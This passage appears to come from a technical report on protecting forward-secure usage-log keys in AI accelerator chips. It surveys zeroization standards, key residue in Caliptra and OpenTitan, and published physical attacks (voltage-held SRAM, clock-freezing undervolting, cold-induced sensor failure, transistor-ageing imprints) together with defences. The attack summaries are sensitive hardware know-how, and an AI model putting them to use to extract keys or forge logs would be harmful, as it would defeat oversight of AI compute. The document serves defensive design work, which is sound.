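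At level 1 of the standard's four security levels, an operator may perform the zeroization by following a written procedure. *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, a change log from the US standards agency NIST, records that in September 2025 NIST removed such procedures from its guidance on completion indicators because the indicator requirement does not cover level 1. The operator is the adversary for a usage log, so a chip that met only level 1 could leave the erasure to someone with a reason to skip it.

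From level 2 upwards, ISO/IEC 19790, the international standard that FIPS 140-3 adopts, does not accept overwriting one unprotected secret with another as zeroization. A chip that writes K₄ directly over K₃ would therefore not comply. To comply, it could hold K₄ in the hash engine's output, write zeros or random bits to the key's register, and only then store K₄ there. With a register that wide, the extra write takes one clock cycle.

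Zeroization often happens once, when a device goes out of service. Microchip's *Zeroization Flow* describes a thorough procedure for non-volatile memory. A flag stays set until the device has scrubbed the memory and verified the result, so an interrupted procedure resumes at the next boot and a failed one runs again. The device then issues a certificate in response to a fresh challenge, so nobody can replay an old one. A chip that keeps a usage log, however, must erase keys at the end of every epoch and keep working afterward.

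The main US guidance on wiping storage is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88; Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), whose second revision replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. NIST describes sanitization as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". This suits forward security better than a rule about which bits to write. Of the three grades of sanitization, *Clear* protects against recovery through the device's normal interfaces, *Purge* protects against laboratory techniques, and *Destroy* also leaves the medium unusable. An expired log key needs Purge because Clear is too weak if the owner has a laboratory, as they may, and Destroy would ruin a register that must be reused in the next epoch.

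According to NIST, the new revision replaces most of its technical instructions with references to other standards, such as IEEE 2883 for storage devices. It keeps and expands the guidance on cryptographic erase, including how to sanitize the key. For that step, it relies on zeroization as defined in ISO/IEC 19790. It also addresses how to establish trust in a vendor's implementation. Neither standard lists the places inside a particular chip where copies of a key may remain, so the designer has to find them.

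### Where one key update leaves copies

For example, a chip might have a small control processor, a few key slots, an HMAC engine, and SRAM with error correction. At the end of epoch 3, it has to replace K₃ with K₄.

1. K₃ moves from its key slot to the HMAC engine's input register. If it crosses a bus 32 bits at a time, each pipeline register or buffer on the way keeps the last word it carried until the next transfer.
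2. The engine combines K₃ with two fixed constants and hashes each result. The two intermediate hash values are as dangerous as the key, because anyone who has them can compute HMAC under K₃ for any message, including "tag" and "evolve". Some designs store them deliberately to save time.
3. K₄ appears in the engine's output register, and the chip writes it to the key slot. The engine's internal registers may still contain the remains of the calculation.
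4. If firmware handles the keys, K₃ also enters the processor's registers. An interrupt at that moment can copy those registers to the stack, an area of SRAM that holds temporary data. Even careful code can fail here, because a compiler may remove the instruction that wipes a variable if the program never reads the variable again.
5. SRAM with error correction typically stores eight check bits for every 64 bits of data, or 32 for a 256-bit key. An ordinary write updates them, but a fast-clear circuit that resets only the data bits would leave them behind.

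Scan chains and crash dumps can then carry these copies out of the chip. A *scan chain* is a test circuit that links flip-flops in a line so the factory can shift out their contents and look for defects. An owner who activates it could read whatever keys the flip-flops hold. A *crash dump* is a copy of the processor's memory that firmware saves after a fault so engineers can find the cause. On an AI accelerator, it would probably go to the host's disk, where the chip cannot erase it.

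The older a leftover key is, the more epochs it exposes. In the HMAC engine, each update overwrites what the previous one left behind, so the leftovers usually expose one extra epoch. It is harder to predict how long a copy will last on the stack. If an interrupt left a copy of K₁ in a part of the stack that the firmware rarely reaches, it could stay there for months and would expose every epoch, however carefully the key slots were wiped. The best protection is to keep keys out of the processor entirely, as two open-source designs do.

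### Caliptra's key vault

Caliptra is a security block that chipmakers can build into data-centre processors. It contains a small processor, several cryptographic engines and a *key vault* with 24 entries of 512 bits. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, revision 2.1, Caliptra's processor has no path for reading or writing the keys in the vault. Firmware only selects which entry an engine uses and where the engine puts the result.

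The vault suits an HMAC chain well. The HMAC engine reads K₃ from one entry and writes K₄ to another, without either key passing through firmware. When the operation ends, the hardware clears the key from the engine's input registers. The firmware then confirms that the write of K₄ succeeded and sets a bit that clears K₃'s entry. The engine also has a *zeroize* input that clears its internal registers, including the intermediate hash values, if the firmware uses it after every update.

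The function that evolves the key should be HMAC rather than a plain hash. The vault allows keys to be used with HMAC but not with the SHA-2 hash cores, so a scheme like Schneier and Kelsey's, which replaces each key with its hash, would have to expose the key to firmware. CHIPS Alliance also does not protect the hash cores against power measurements, because it considers their inputs not secret, whereas the HMAC engine masks its calculations with random values.

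Two of the vault's rules would interfere with logging. Firmware can clear an entry only while the entry is unlocked, and a lock lasts until a reset, so firmware that locked K₃ to protect it could not destroy it at the end of the epoch. Firmware also cannot read any result that an engine computes with a vault key, but a log tag has to leave the chip. A chipmaker would need to add an output for tags and restrict it to the tag key. Without that restriction, firmware could request HMAC(K₃, "evolve") and receive K₄.

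Making a key unreadable does not erase it. If the firmware fails to clear K₃, an owner who later takes control of the firmware still cannot read the key, but can instruct the engine to use it. If the engine can output tags, the owner could then forge log entries for epoch 3.

When someone switches Caliptra to debug mode, which lets engineers inspect the chip's internals, the hardware clears all device secrets at once. It fills the vault with a fixed pattern, by default the repeated hexadecimal digit A or 5 (alternating ones and zeros), and zeroizes the cryptographic engines. If the switch comes near the end of an HMAC computation, which takes 310 clock cycles for a short message (0.775 microseconds at 400 MHz), the new key might still reach the vault just after the wipe. The hardware therefore alerts the firmware, which has to trigger a second clear before it opens the debug port, so erasing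 such a key depends on the firmware working correctly.

A firmware update resets only the processor. The other registers and both of the processor's 256-kilobyte memories keep their contents, so the current key survives in the vault and the log's chain continues. But if the old firmware left a key in its data memory, that copy also survives, and the new firmware can read it. Firmware that has handled any keys itself should therefore wipe its data memory before it requests the update.

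CHIPS Alliance also lists measures for a feature that delivers encryption keys to storage drives. These include flushing the transfer buffers, so that secrets cannot leak through a scan chain, and flushing the path from the encryption engine to the vault. A log would not use either path, but the designers evidently think keys can remain in buffers, and any new path for log keys would also need to be flushed.

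### OpenTitan's key manager

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a complete security chip. Its *key manager* is a hardware block that derives keys in sequence and hides them from software. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the original version describes a one-way series of states. At each step, the block runs KMAC, a keyed function similar to HMAC but based on the SHA-3 hash, and replaces the input key with the output. Nothing can reverse a step until the chip restarts.

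This is key evolution in hardware, but the original version derives only three successive keys before disabling itself, which is too few for a log. Engineers designed it for the stages of chip startup, and a log with hourly epochs would use up the keys within hours.

The newer version removes this limit. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for that block describes several key slots, each with its own policy settings. Once the chip has passed its start-up stages, software can advance a key any number of times. If the *retain parent* setting is off, the new key must go into the same slot as the old one and replaces it, which is almost exactly what the chain needs. If the setting is on, the new key must go into a different, empty slot, and the old one stays until software explicitly erases it. Software chooses the setting at every advance, so one mistake would preserve an old chain key indefinitely.

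The key manager can derive the tag key Tᵢ from Kᵢ and load it directly into an engine through a *sideload* register, which software cannot read. But advancing from K₃ to K₄ does not clear T₃ from that register. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* says that a generated key remains valid until software clears it, another key replaces it, or the key manager enters its *Invalid* state. If the chip advances on the hour but derives T₄ only when the next entry arrives, T₃ may stay usable for most of another hour, and anyone who recovers it can forge log entries for epoch 3. The firmware should clear the sideload register as part of every key update.

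The key manager has two shutdown states, Disabled and Invalid, and only Invalid is suitable for a tamper response. Disabled wipes the internal key slots but preserves the sideloaded keys and any key that software has requested for itself, so that the chip can keep using them. Invalid, which follows a hardware fault or a command from the chip's life-cycle controller, wipes all of these keys. A tamper sensor that triggered only Disabled would leave the current tag key in place.

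OpenTitan handles an operation in progress differently from Caliptra. If its original key manager receives a shutdown command during a derivation, it continuously overwrites all its keys with random bits until the derivation finishes. This prevents a late result from being retained, and it does not depend on firmware.

Random bits also reveal less than a fixed pattern during the overwrite. A register's power consumption depends on how many of its bits change, so overwriting a key with zeros can show how many ones it contained. Wiping a 256-bit key in a single step gives an attacker with perfect measurements about 5 bits of information. If the chip wipes it as eight 32-bit words, the total rises to about 28 bits. Neither is enough to find a key, but either could shorten a search that began with a partial trace. However, the chip can check for a fixed pattern afterwards, whereas a random value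 looks just like a key.

OpenTitan also stores each key as two *shares*, random-looking values that give the key only when combined. This makes partial traces much less useful. Suppose an owner can again recover 216 of every 256 bits from an old register. To learn one bit of the key, the owner now needs the matching bit from each share. If the gaps in the two shares are independent, the owner learns only about 182 bits of the key, and searching for the other 74 would take up to 1.2 million years instead of 37 minutes. Splitting the key gives no protection if the owner can read both shares completely.

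| Place where a copy can stay | Caliptra 2.1 | OpenTitan's newer key manager |
|---|---|---|
| Key slot | Firmware clears an unlocked entry; debug mode clears them all | Advancing in place replaces the old key; a retained key needs an explicit erase |
| Hash engine | Hardware clears the input key; a zeroize input clears the rest | Firmware must clear sideloaded keys; the engine must clear its own working state |
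| Bus and pipeline registers | Flushing specified for the storage-key paths | Direct connections carry keys to the engines; leftovers there need a separate check |
| Processor memory | Vault keys never enter it | Slot keys never enter it, but keys requested by software can |
| Error-correction bits | Chipmaker must check | Chipmaker must check |
| Scan chains | Entering scan mode zeroizes the engines | The life-cycle controller can order a full wipe |
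| Crash dumps | Processor memory contains no vault keys to dump | A dump could include keys requested by software |

The protection in the last row holds only if the dump is limited to the processor's memory. Engineers investigating a rare fault may want the contents of every register on the chip, and a debugging tool that collected them could bypass the barriers around the keys. A chipmaker would have to prevent any such tool from reading the key slots, the sideload registers and the engines' working state, or wipe them before the tool runs. Wiping would also destroy the current chain key, so every crash would end the log and require a new starting key.

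## Keys that outlast a power cut or a stopped clock

Cutting the power should erase every key in a chip's registers and SRAM at once. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026), a paper on smart-home security, describes SRAM retention after a brief power loss as minimal even at very low temperatures, and notes that many secure systems keep their secrets in on-chip SRAM for that reason.

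A chip that loses all power usually loses the key too. But an owner may be able to cut power to most of the chip while keeping it on in the part that holds the key, or to leave the whole chip with enough voltage to store the key but too little to erase it.

### How a memory cell keeps its bit

An SRAM cell stores a bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each inverter's output is the other's input, so a high voltage on one side holds the other side low, which holds the first side high. The cell has six transistors, two in each inverter and two that connect the cell to the wires used to read and write it. A flip-flop keeps its bit in a similar loop.

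A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. While the power is on, the supply replaces the charge that leaks from the high side of the cell. The lowest supply voltage at which the cell still keeps its bit is its *data-retention voltage*, which is well below the chip's normal operating voltage.

Without a supply, the charge drains away. Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, estimate how long the bit lasts as

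t ≈ C × ΔV / I, where I ∝ exp(−qV/ηkT).

C is the capacitance of the high side, ΔV is the voltage it can lose before the bit is gone, and I is the leakage current. In the second formula, V is the transistor's threshold voltage, T the absolute temperature, q the charge of an electron, k Boltzmann's constant, and η a factor that depends on how the transistor is built. Leakage rises exponentially with temperature, so a warm cell loses its bit sooner. When the power returns, small manufacturing differences between the cell's two sides determine whether it starts as a 0 or a 1, and most cells start the same way every time.

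Hoque and colleagues found that a bit in a microcontroller's built-in SRAM lasted 24 milliseconds on average at room temperature. A test image began to show damage after about 14 milliseconds and was gone after 45. At −25 °C, the image was still almost intact after 600 milliseconds. The formula, fitted to these figures, gives only two or three milliseconds at 70 °C, a plausible temperature for a busy accelerator.

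How long a chip holds data without power also depends on its manufacturing process. Of three memory chips from the 250, 150 and 90-nanometre generations, the newest lost its data soonest because its transistors leaked most. The trend suggests that SRAM in an AI accelerator, which is many generations newer, would lose data even faster, but transistor designs have changed so much since then that someone would have to measure it.

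### Keeping one part of the chip powered

A *cold boot attack* chills a memory so that its contents survive a brief power cut, then restarts the machine with software that copies them. It works well on DRAM. Mahmod and Hicks tried it on the caches inside a Raspberry Pi 4's processor in *SRAM Has No Chill* (2025, revised from a 2022 paper). After a power cut of a few milliseconds, the share of wrong bits was 50.14% at 0 °C, 50.06% at −5 °C and 50.39% at −40 °C, which is no better than guessing. The cells had also returned to within about 10% of their usual start-up pattern, so the old data was gone.

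This seems to conflict with the microcontroller that kept an image for 600 milliseconds at −25 °C. The manufacturing process most likely explains the difference, since the Raspberry Pi's processor is a much more modern chip. Mahmod and Hicks cite earlier research in which SRAM kept some of its data for a few milliseconds, but only below −110 °C.

They then found a way to keep the data without cooling. Large chips divide their circuits into *power domains*, each with its own supply pins, so that the chip can adjust or switch off one part without affecting the others. In their *Volt Boot* attack, an outside supply holds one domain at its normal voltage while the rest of the chip loses power and restarts. The SRAM in that domain never loses power, so the attack doesn't depend on its retention time or manufacturing process.

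*SRAM Has No Chill* reports results for three processors. On two Raspberry Pi models, the first-level caches and a set of large processor registers kept their contents without error. On the third, a multimedia processor, 2.7% of the bits recovered from a 128-kilobyte internal memory were wrong because the chip's start-up code had used part of that memory before anyone could read it. Start-up code also overwrote the Raspberry Pis' second-level caches, leaving nothing to recover. While Linux was running, a 4-kilobyte array was recovered in full, but arrays that filled the cache were only 86% to 92% complete because other programs had displaced some of the data. Since all of these errors came from software overwriting the cells, a 256-bit key in a small register that nothing else uses would probably survive intact.

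To read the memory, the attacker has to run software of their own after the restart. That points to several defences, and *SRAM Has No Chill* considers the main ones:

- Wiping memory as part of the shutdown sequence does not help, because a sudden disconnection stops the chip before the sequence can run.
- Merging the power domains would work, but at too high a cost in performance and efficiency.
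- Wiping the memory in hardware at start-up, before any software runs, makes the retained data useless.
- Accepting only start-up software signed by the manufacturer keeps the attacker's program off the chip.

Wiping at start-up was uncommon on the devices that the two researchers tested, but it is practical. *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (2015) reports that a PC processor cleared its cache before software could read it. Wiping a few key slots would take almost no time. It would also destroy the current chain key, so the log could continue after a restart only if the chip had saved that key elsewhere.

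Firmware cannot read the keys in a block like Caliptra's key vault, which prevents the last step of Volt Boot. The owner would then have to read the key directly from the silicon. A running chip may change or wipe its registers at any moment, so the owner would first have to keep their contents from changing.

### An alarm that cannot erase

A flip-flop takes a new value only at a *clock edge*, the instant when the chip's timing signal rises. If the clock stops, a key held in flip-flops therefore stays there and can't be overwritten. Holding a key also takes less voltage than overwriting it, so as the supply voltage falls, a chip's transistors can become too weak to pass the clock signal along while its memory cells still hold their bits.

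Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025), in *Chypnosis*, showed that an attacker can put a chip into this state on purpose by lowering its voltage very quickly. They tested two AMD FPGAs, the Artix-7 and Kintex-7, and Microchip's PolarFire SoC, which combines an FPGA with processor cores. The PolarFire stayed in this state over a wide range of voltages, from about 0.9 volts down to 0.2. When the voltage came back, a counter on the chip continued from where it had stopped.

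The protective circuits failed in two ways. Two published clock sensors detected the stopped clock and raised an alarm, which selected random values to overwrite the secret registers, but no clock edge arrived to store those values. AMD's built-in voltage monitor and Microchip's anti-tamper module did not raise an alarm. Both had caught a slower drop in voltage, so they were working as designed but could not react quickly enough to a fast one.

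The researchers also tested OpenTitan's alert handler, the block that controls how the chip responds to a sensor, on an FPGA version of the design. At its fastest setting, the handler can respond in as few as four clock cycles, but the voltage fell before the sensor's warning got through, and the key registers were not overwritten.

AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* notes that an attacker who has frozen a chip has unlimited time to extract its data. Mitard and colleagues could tell whether a register held a 0 or a 1 by scanning the silicon with a laser. They also recovered the first byte of an encryption key that the circuit had split into three shares, by measuring how the chip's power wiring reflected radio-frequency signals. Splitting a key normally forces an attacker to combine many noisy measurements while the shares keep changing, but in a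 frozen chip the shares stay the same. One byte is far from a full 256-bit key. The attacker also had to study a practice device beforehand, though the owner of ten thousand identical accelerators would have plenty to practice on.

This work did not include tests on an AI accelerator. Mitard and colleagues acknowledge that FPGAs may be more vulnerable than fixed-function chips because FPGA wiring has more capacitance. But the AMD and Microchip sensors they defeated are fixed circuits. AMD says the attack can work on any chip that lacks an effective way to clear its secrets when the voltage drops.

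The researchers told both manufacturers before Ruhr University Bochum (2025) publicised the work in October. In September, Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) had listed the PolarFire SoC as affected, and AMD had said it believed the Artix-7 and Kintex-7 were affected. When AMD revised its bulletin in December, it was still investigating many other products, including its Alveo data-centre cards. Both companies advise customers to add a clock monitor and a reset that needs no clock. AMD says these measures can be effective but that it has not confirmed this.

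### Clearing a key without a clock

Many flip-flops have an extra input that forces them to a fixed value, either 0 or 1 depending on the type, without waiting for a clock edge. Mitard and colleagues found that these inputs still worked when the voltage was too low for the clock.

Forcing every bit of a key to 0 would reveal through power consumption how many of the bits were 1, as overwriting with zeros does. The researchers' design therefore stores each bit in a pair of flip-flops, one that clears to 0 and one that clears to 1. One flip-flop holds the bit and the other holds its opposite, with a random choice made in advance deciding which holds which. When the alarm clears a pair, both flip-flops change or neither does, with equal probability whatever the bit was, so the power consumption reveals nothing about the key.

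This design stopped the attack on both the AMD and the Microchip chips. Together with its sensor, it raised the power consumption of a small encryption circuit by 23%, lowered the circuit's top clock speed by 23%, and multiplied its number of registers by 2.4. If a key is split into shares, only one share needs this protection.

Ordinary SRAM cells have no such input, so a designer who wants this kind of clearing should keep log keys in flip-flops or encrypt the SRAM under a key held in flip-flops. With encryption, clearing the one small register that holds the key makes the SRAM contents unreadable.

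### What cold does to the sensors

Clearing without a clock still requires a sensor to notice the attack in time. In September 2026, Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Chypothermia*, showed that cold can prevent this. They tested AMD's Zynq UltraScale+ and Spartan-7 and a Microchip PolarFire. Under liquid nitrogen, a clock or the whole chip stopped while the data stayed in place:

| Chip | Clock failed at about | What the researchers saw |
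|---|---|---|
| Zynq UltraScale+ | −100 °C | The temperature and voltage monitor kept showing its last readings |
| PolarFire | −150 °C | The chip froze for more than five minutes, then resumed its counts when warmed |
| Spartan-7 | −176 °C | The signal that should report a lost clock did not change |

Deep cold disrupts analogue circuits such as clock generators and sensors, because they depend on finely balanced voltages. Digital logic tolerates the cold much better, because its voltages only have to register as high or low.

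Cooling takes time, so a chip with a working temperature alarm could wipe its keys before its circuits failed. The researchers therefore also tried mild cold combined with a fast voltage drop. They put a cut-down OpenTitan on the Spartan-7, added the clockless clearing described above, and set a temperature alarm at −40 °C. At room temperature, the sensor detected the voltage drop and the chip wiped its encryption key. With the surrounding air at −36 °C, the sensor did not react in time, and the key was still in its registers when the chip woke up.

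The sensor times how long a signal takes to pass through a chain of logic gates. In many modern chips, the gates slow down as they get colder, so the sensor takes longer to detect that the clock has stopped. By then there was too little voltage left for it to respond, so nothing triggered the clearing circuit, which had not itself failed.

Dana and colleagues propose heating the sensor. They surrounded it with 1,500 small oscillators that turn on only when the chip falls below −29 °C and produce heat by switching constantly. This warmed the chip by about 6.5 °C, enough for the sensor to work again. While running, the heater raised the chip core's power consumption from 30 to 323 milliwatts. The heater relies on an on-chip temperature sensor, so it could fail if an attacker disabled that sensor first. It also does not suit every chip. The PolarFire's logic became faster in moderate cold, so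 an attacker might have to heat that chip instead.

The researchers set such a low alarm threshold because FPGAs also go into drones and equipment for the Arctic, where −40 °C is common. The problem is easier for a data-centre accelerator, which has no reason to operate below freezing. Its designer could set the alarm at 5 °C and have it wipe the keys long before the cold slowed the sensor. AMD and Microchip both acknowledged the findings in June 2026, and neither asked for more time before publication.

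### What a frozen chip gives away

Suppose the owner freezes a logging chip during epoch 5 and reads its registers. They find K₅ and perhaps T₅, the tag key for that epoch. They do not find K₄, because the chip overwrote it at the end of epoch 4, while the voltage was normal and the clock was running. Volt Boot, Chypnosis and Chypothermia all preserve what is in the cells at the moment of attack. None of them brings back a value that the chip has already replaced. (Slow ageing of the transistors can leave a trace of such a value, which is a separate problem.)

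In the forgery game, this counts as a compromise in epoch 5, so forward security protects epochs 1 to 4. There are three complications.

The owner can take as long as they like to read a frozen chip, so they may also find copies of older keys that the firmware or an engine left behind. This makes careful clean-up at the end of each epoch more important, since a chip with a stopped clock can't do it later.

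An owner who stopped the clock during the brief overlap between K₄ and K₅ would gain one more epoch.

The owner can also interfere with the chip long before reading the key. Mitard and colleagues found that as the voltage falls, registers increasingly fail to take new values. If an owner could make a chip miss the update at the end of epoch 3 and then keep running, K₃ would remain in its slot, and the owner could extract it weeks later. The protected part of the log therefore ends when the owner first interferes with the chip. A chip can limit this by checking after each update that the slot has changed, and it can stop making tags if it has not.

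### Erasing on an alarm or on a schedule

A designer could have the chip keep one fixed key and wipe it when a sensor detects tampering, or have it replace the key at every epoch regardless. Suppose a chip starts logging on 1 January and a verifier will collect the log on 31 December. The owner freezes the chip at noon on 1 December, when it has logged 8,028 hours.

| Policy | What the owner can forge if the alarm wipes the key | What the owner can forge if it does not |
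|---|---|---|
| One fixed key, wiped on an alarm | Nothing, but logging stops | All 8,028 past hours and everything later |
| New key every hour, no alarm | No alarm to rely on | The current hour and everything later |
| New key every hour, and a wipe on an alarm | Nothing, but logging stops | The current hour and everything later |

With a fixed key, the whole record depends on a single wipe succeeding at a time, voltage and temperature the owner controls. The owner can practise on spare chips until the wipe fails. With hourly replacement, the chip has already replaced its key 8,028 times under normal conditions before the attack, and it does not need to detect the attack to do so. AMD similarly says that, under good security practice, keys stay in registers for only a limited time.

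But replacing the key every hour does not protect later log entries. The owner can copy K₅, restore the voltage and let the chip carry on, since neither method necessarily damages it. They then have a working accelerator and can forge its log from that hour onwards, including entries to fill the gap while the chip was frozen. Only a successful wipe prevents this, so a chip needs both hourly key replacement and wiping.

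The chip has to wipe the key with a clear that works without a clock. Evolving the key as soon as a sensor fires would not work, because HMAC needs clock cycles and a chip with a stopped clock has none. The chip could not log the alarm either.

Wiping keys in response to an alarm has a drawback that matters more for a usage log than for most devices. If a payment terminal wipes its keys, a thief gets nothing and the owner can replace the terminal, but an accelerator that wipes its log key can no longer log its work, although the entries it has already tagged stay valid. An owner who wanted to run an undeclared job could chill the chip on purpose to set off the alarm, then blame a cooling fault. The chip should therefore refuse to do any more AI work until the verifier has given it a new starting key. If the chip cannot enforce that, the verifier can treat the gap in the log like deleted entries.

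## Imprints left by ageing transistors

An attacker who freezes a chip can read only the keys it holds at that moment, but transistor ageing could expose a forward-secure log's old keys even if the chip replaced them correctly and on time. Storing a key in memory wears the transistors unevenly, in a pattern that depends on the key's bits. The wear persists without power and outlasts the key, sometimes by months. Engineers call this *imprinting*.

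### How a stored bit ages its cell

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. While it is on, the electric field draws charge into defects in and around the thin insulating layer under the gate, and the trapped charge raises the threshold. The transistor then carries less current and switches more slowly. This effect is called *bias temperature instability* (BTI) because higher voltage and higher temperature both strengthen it.

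Each of the two inverters in an SRAM cell has a p-type transistor, which pulls the output up to 1, and an n-type transistor, which pulls it down to 0. Mahmod and Hicks explain in *UnTrustZone* that the value the cell holds determines which two of these four transistors age. Call the inverters A and B, and let the cell's value be A's output. When the cell holds a 1, A's p-type and B's n-type transistors are on, so they age. When it holds a 0, the other two are on and age instead. The p-type transistors usually age more, although n-type ageing has become significant in modern designs.

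When the power comes on, both outputs start low and rise, and the faster inverter forces the other's output back to 0. Manufacturing differences usually determine which inverter is faster, and in one microcontroller that Mahmod and Hicks tested, about 90% of the cells started in the same state every time. But holding a 1 for long enough slows inverter A, which makes the cell more likely to start as a 0. *Silicon Dating* (2020) calls this data-directed ageing, since each cell drifts towards the opposite of what it stored. An attacker can therefore read the memory just after power-on, flip every bit, and treat the result as a guess at the old contents.

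On a new chip, that guess would be right for half the bits by chance. Ageing makes the guess more accurate only where it reverses a cell's natural bias, and some cells' biases are too strong to reverse.

When a transistor turns off, some of the trapped charge escapes and the threshold partly recovers. *Si/SiO2 MOSFET Reliability Physics* (2024) notes that part of this recovery is quick, which an older theory could not explain because it predicted slow recovery. Some traps take far longer to empty. *Efficient Quantum-Mechanical Modeling of Nonradiative Charge Transfer Processes* (2026) simulates stress lasting from a hundredth of a second to nearly three hours, and samples the recovery at logarithmically spaced times to capture both its fast and slow parts.

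Imprints fade much faster at higher temperatures. *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* (Gutmann, 2001) cites tests in which the read times of aged SRAM returned to normal after about an hour and a half at 75 °C, three days at 50 °C, nearly two months at 20 °C and about three years at 0 °C. A busy accelerator should therefore lose its imprints much faster than an idle one. An owner who wanted to preserve an imprint would switch the chip off and keep it cold.

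### Data recovered from used memory

Gutmann is the usual starting point for this subject. The most extreme case he reports is a security module that banks used to process PINs. Its 1980s SRAM had held the same master keys for so long that they reappeared almost intact at power-on. They were DES keys, which include a parity bit for every seven key bits, and the parity bits helped to recover the missing key bits. He does not give the process generation, but SRAM of that period had features of around a micrometre or more.

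Gutmann thought that newer SRAM was less likely to show its old contents so openly, but that laboratory measurements could still detect the ageing. In one series of tests, threshold voltages changed measurably after 100 to 500 seconds of stress. He concluded that no cell should hold a sensitive value for more than a few minutes. A log with hourly epochs keeps each key for longer than that, so the size of the imprint matters.

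McMahan, Cui and colleagues, in *Challenging On-Chip SRAM Security with Boot-State Statistics*, measured this imprint on 130-nanometre microcontrollers. They wrote the same 2,048-bit secret about 100,000 times into each of three heated chips and compared the cells' start-up states before and after. Using data from all three chips, they predicted 27.3% of the bits correctly and 3.8% wrongly, and made no prediction for the rest. The imprint was durable, with the average weakly biased cell moving by only 1.5% in a week of daily measurements on one chip.

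Hovanes, Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs*, stored a black-and-white image in six commercial memory chips at 85 °C and an ordinary 1.65 volts. They do not give the chips' process generation. Part of the image was recoverable after four hours, and after 12 hours a single chip gave a clear impression of it. Their method compares each cell's power-on state with a record from when the chip was new, which they assume a dishonest manufacturer might keep. The owner of an AI chip could make such a record on delivery, if the chip let them read the cells. Even with the record, one chip can reveal only part of the image, because in roughly half the cells ageing strengthens the existing tendency to start in one state, so the power-on state does not change.

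An attacker can also recover data without a record of the chip's original power-on state. Tisha, Odom and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Secrets*, read the power-on state of aged chips, then aged both sides of every cell until the imbalance from the old data had mostly gone. This approximated the chip's original state, which they compared with the first reading. They used two commercial SRAM chips, again of unstated process generation, divided into 32 segments that all held the same image. They recovered 21% of the image from one segment, 56% from four and 99% from all 32.

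The 21% figure is the relevant one for a log key, because each chip should have its own key. With firmware, by contrast, an attacker can combine readings from as many chips as they can buy, since thousands of chips hold identical copies. An attacker can still get more than one reading of a log key if it sits in several places on one chip. For example, a copy that stays in an engine's input register for the whole epoch provides a second reading of the same bits.

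### Speeding up the ageing

Mahmod and Hicks sped up the imprinting by raising the voltage and temperature of chips while the secret was in memory. This aged the cells in hours by as much as normal operation would in decades. The method worked on 13 devices from eight manufacturers.

The researchers' main target was a security microcontroller that kept a 128-bit encryption key in protected memory. After 16 hours of stress, they had the chip erase all its memory, a step required for full debug access. The erasure worked as designed, but they still recovered the earlier contents of the protected memory with 97.2% accuracy, and the words that contained the key had no errors. About half the bits would have been correct by chance, so the attack is better measured by the other half, where ageing reversed the preferred state of 94% of the cells.

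After 120 hours of stress, the contents of a cache were recovered with 79% accuracy from the Raspberry Pi 3's 40-nanometre processor and 93% accuracy from the Raspberry Pi 4's 28-nanometre processor. Firmware was recovered from a microcontroller, also a 40-nanometre chip, with 87% to 89% accuracy from single devices and 96% by combining three.

Raising the voltage was essential, because at normal voltage and 85 °C the security microcontroller's cells changed insignificantly in 16 hours. This suggests that a key kept for an hour would leave little imprint on that chip, but the result does not hold for all chips. Those that Hovanes and colleagues heated to the same temperature showed part of an image after four hours. The tests also used different measures, since Mahmod and Hicks counted the cells that started as 1, whereas Hovanes and colleagues looked for a picture, which the eye can make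 out from scattered pixels.

### Imprints in wiring, and the gap at current process generations

Keys also age the circuits that carry them. Drewes and colleagues studied the programmable wiring of 16-nanometre FPGAs, in which signals pass through a series of transistors. They held 64 wires at random values for 200 hours at 60 °C and measured how long signals took to cross them. On the shortest wires, which had a delay of 1,000 picoseconds, the difference in travel time between rising and falling signals changed by one or two picoseconds. The direction of the change showed whether the wire had carried a 0 or a 1.

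They then flipped the value on every wire. Wires that had carried a 1 returned to their original timing within 30 to 50 hours, while those that had carried a 0 took more than 200. This difference let the researchers tell 1s from 0s on FPGAs in Amazon's cloud without having measured the wires before the data was there. The imprint was weaker on these FPGAs, which may have had four years of wear. After 200 hours, the timing of their longest wires had changed by at most 2 picoseconds, compared with 10 or 11 on a new board.

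The team also laid out OpenTitan on an FPGA to estimate the length of its key wires. The 256 wires carrying one share of a key to the KMAC engine had an average delay of 318 picoseconds and a maximum of 1,050 picoseconds. On a fixed-function chip, the same connection would pass through fewer transistors, so the effect should be smaller. A designer can reduce it further by driving key wires only while an engine is loading the key, instead of holding them at the key's value for the whole epoch.

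None of these experiments covers the processes used for current AI chips. NVIDIA's H100 uses a 4-nanometre-class process, while the most advanced SRAM with a known generation in these experiments was the Raspberry Pi 4's, at 28 nanometres. The 16-nanometre result concerns wiring. Reliability engineers have studied newer SRAM, and the review *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025) covers work on threshold shifts at 10 nanometres and on power-on states at 16, 14 and 7 nanometres. But they studied whether the memory keeps working, not whether anyone can recover old data from it.

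Newer chips may not be safer. Mahmod and Hicks argue that transistors have shrunk faster than their voltages have fallen, which strengthens electric fields and worsens ageing. Their 40-nanometre microcontroller leaked much more than a 130-nanometre one, despite being stressed for less than half as long. Drewes and colleagues also expect weaker effects in older processes. Accelerators would need direct testing, which a chipmaker could do on its own test chips before deciding where to put log keys.

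### What a partial recovery is worth

Suppose an attacker has a reading of a 256-bit key in which each bit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The uncertainty that remains, in bits, is

256 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)].

At 97.2% accuracy, p is 0.028 and 47 bits of uncertainty remain. An attacker who tests a billion candidates for K₄ per second against K₅ can test 2⁴⁷ of them in 39 hours.

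| Reading of a 256-bit key | Uncertainty left | Time to search |
|---|---|---|
| 98.7% of bits right | 25 bits | Under a second |
| 97.2% right | 47 bits | 39 hours |
| 93.2% right | 92 bits | Over 100 billion years |
| 79% right | 190 bits | Out of reach |
| 21% known for certain, the rest unknown | 202 bits | Out of reach |

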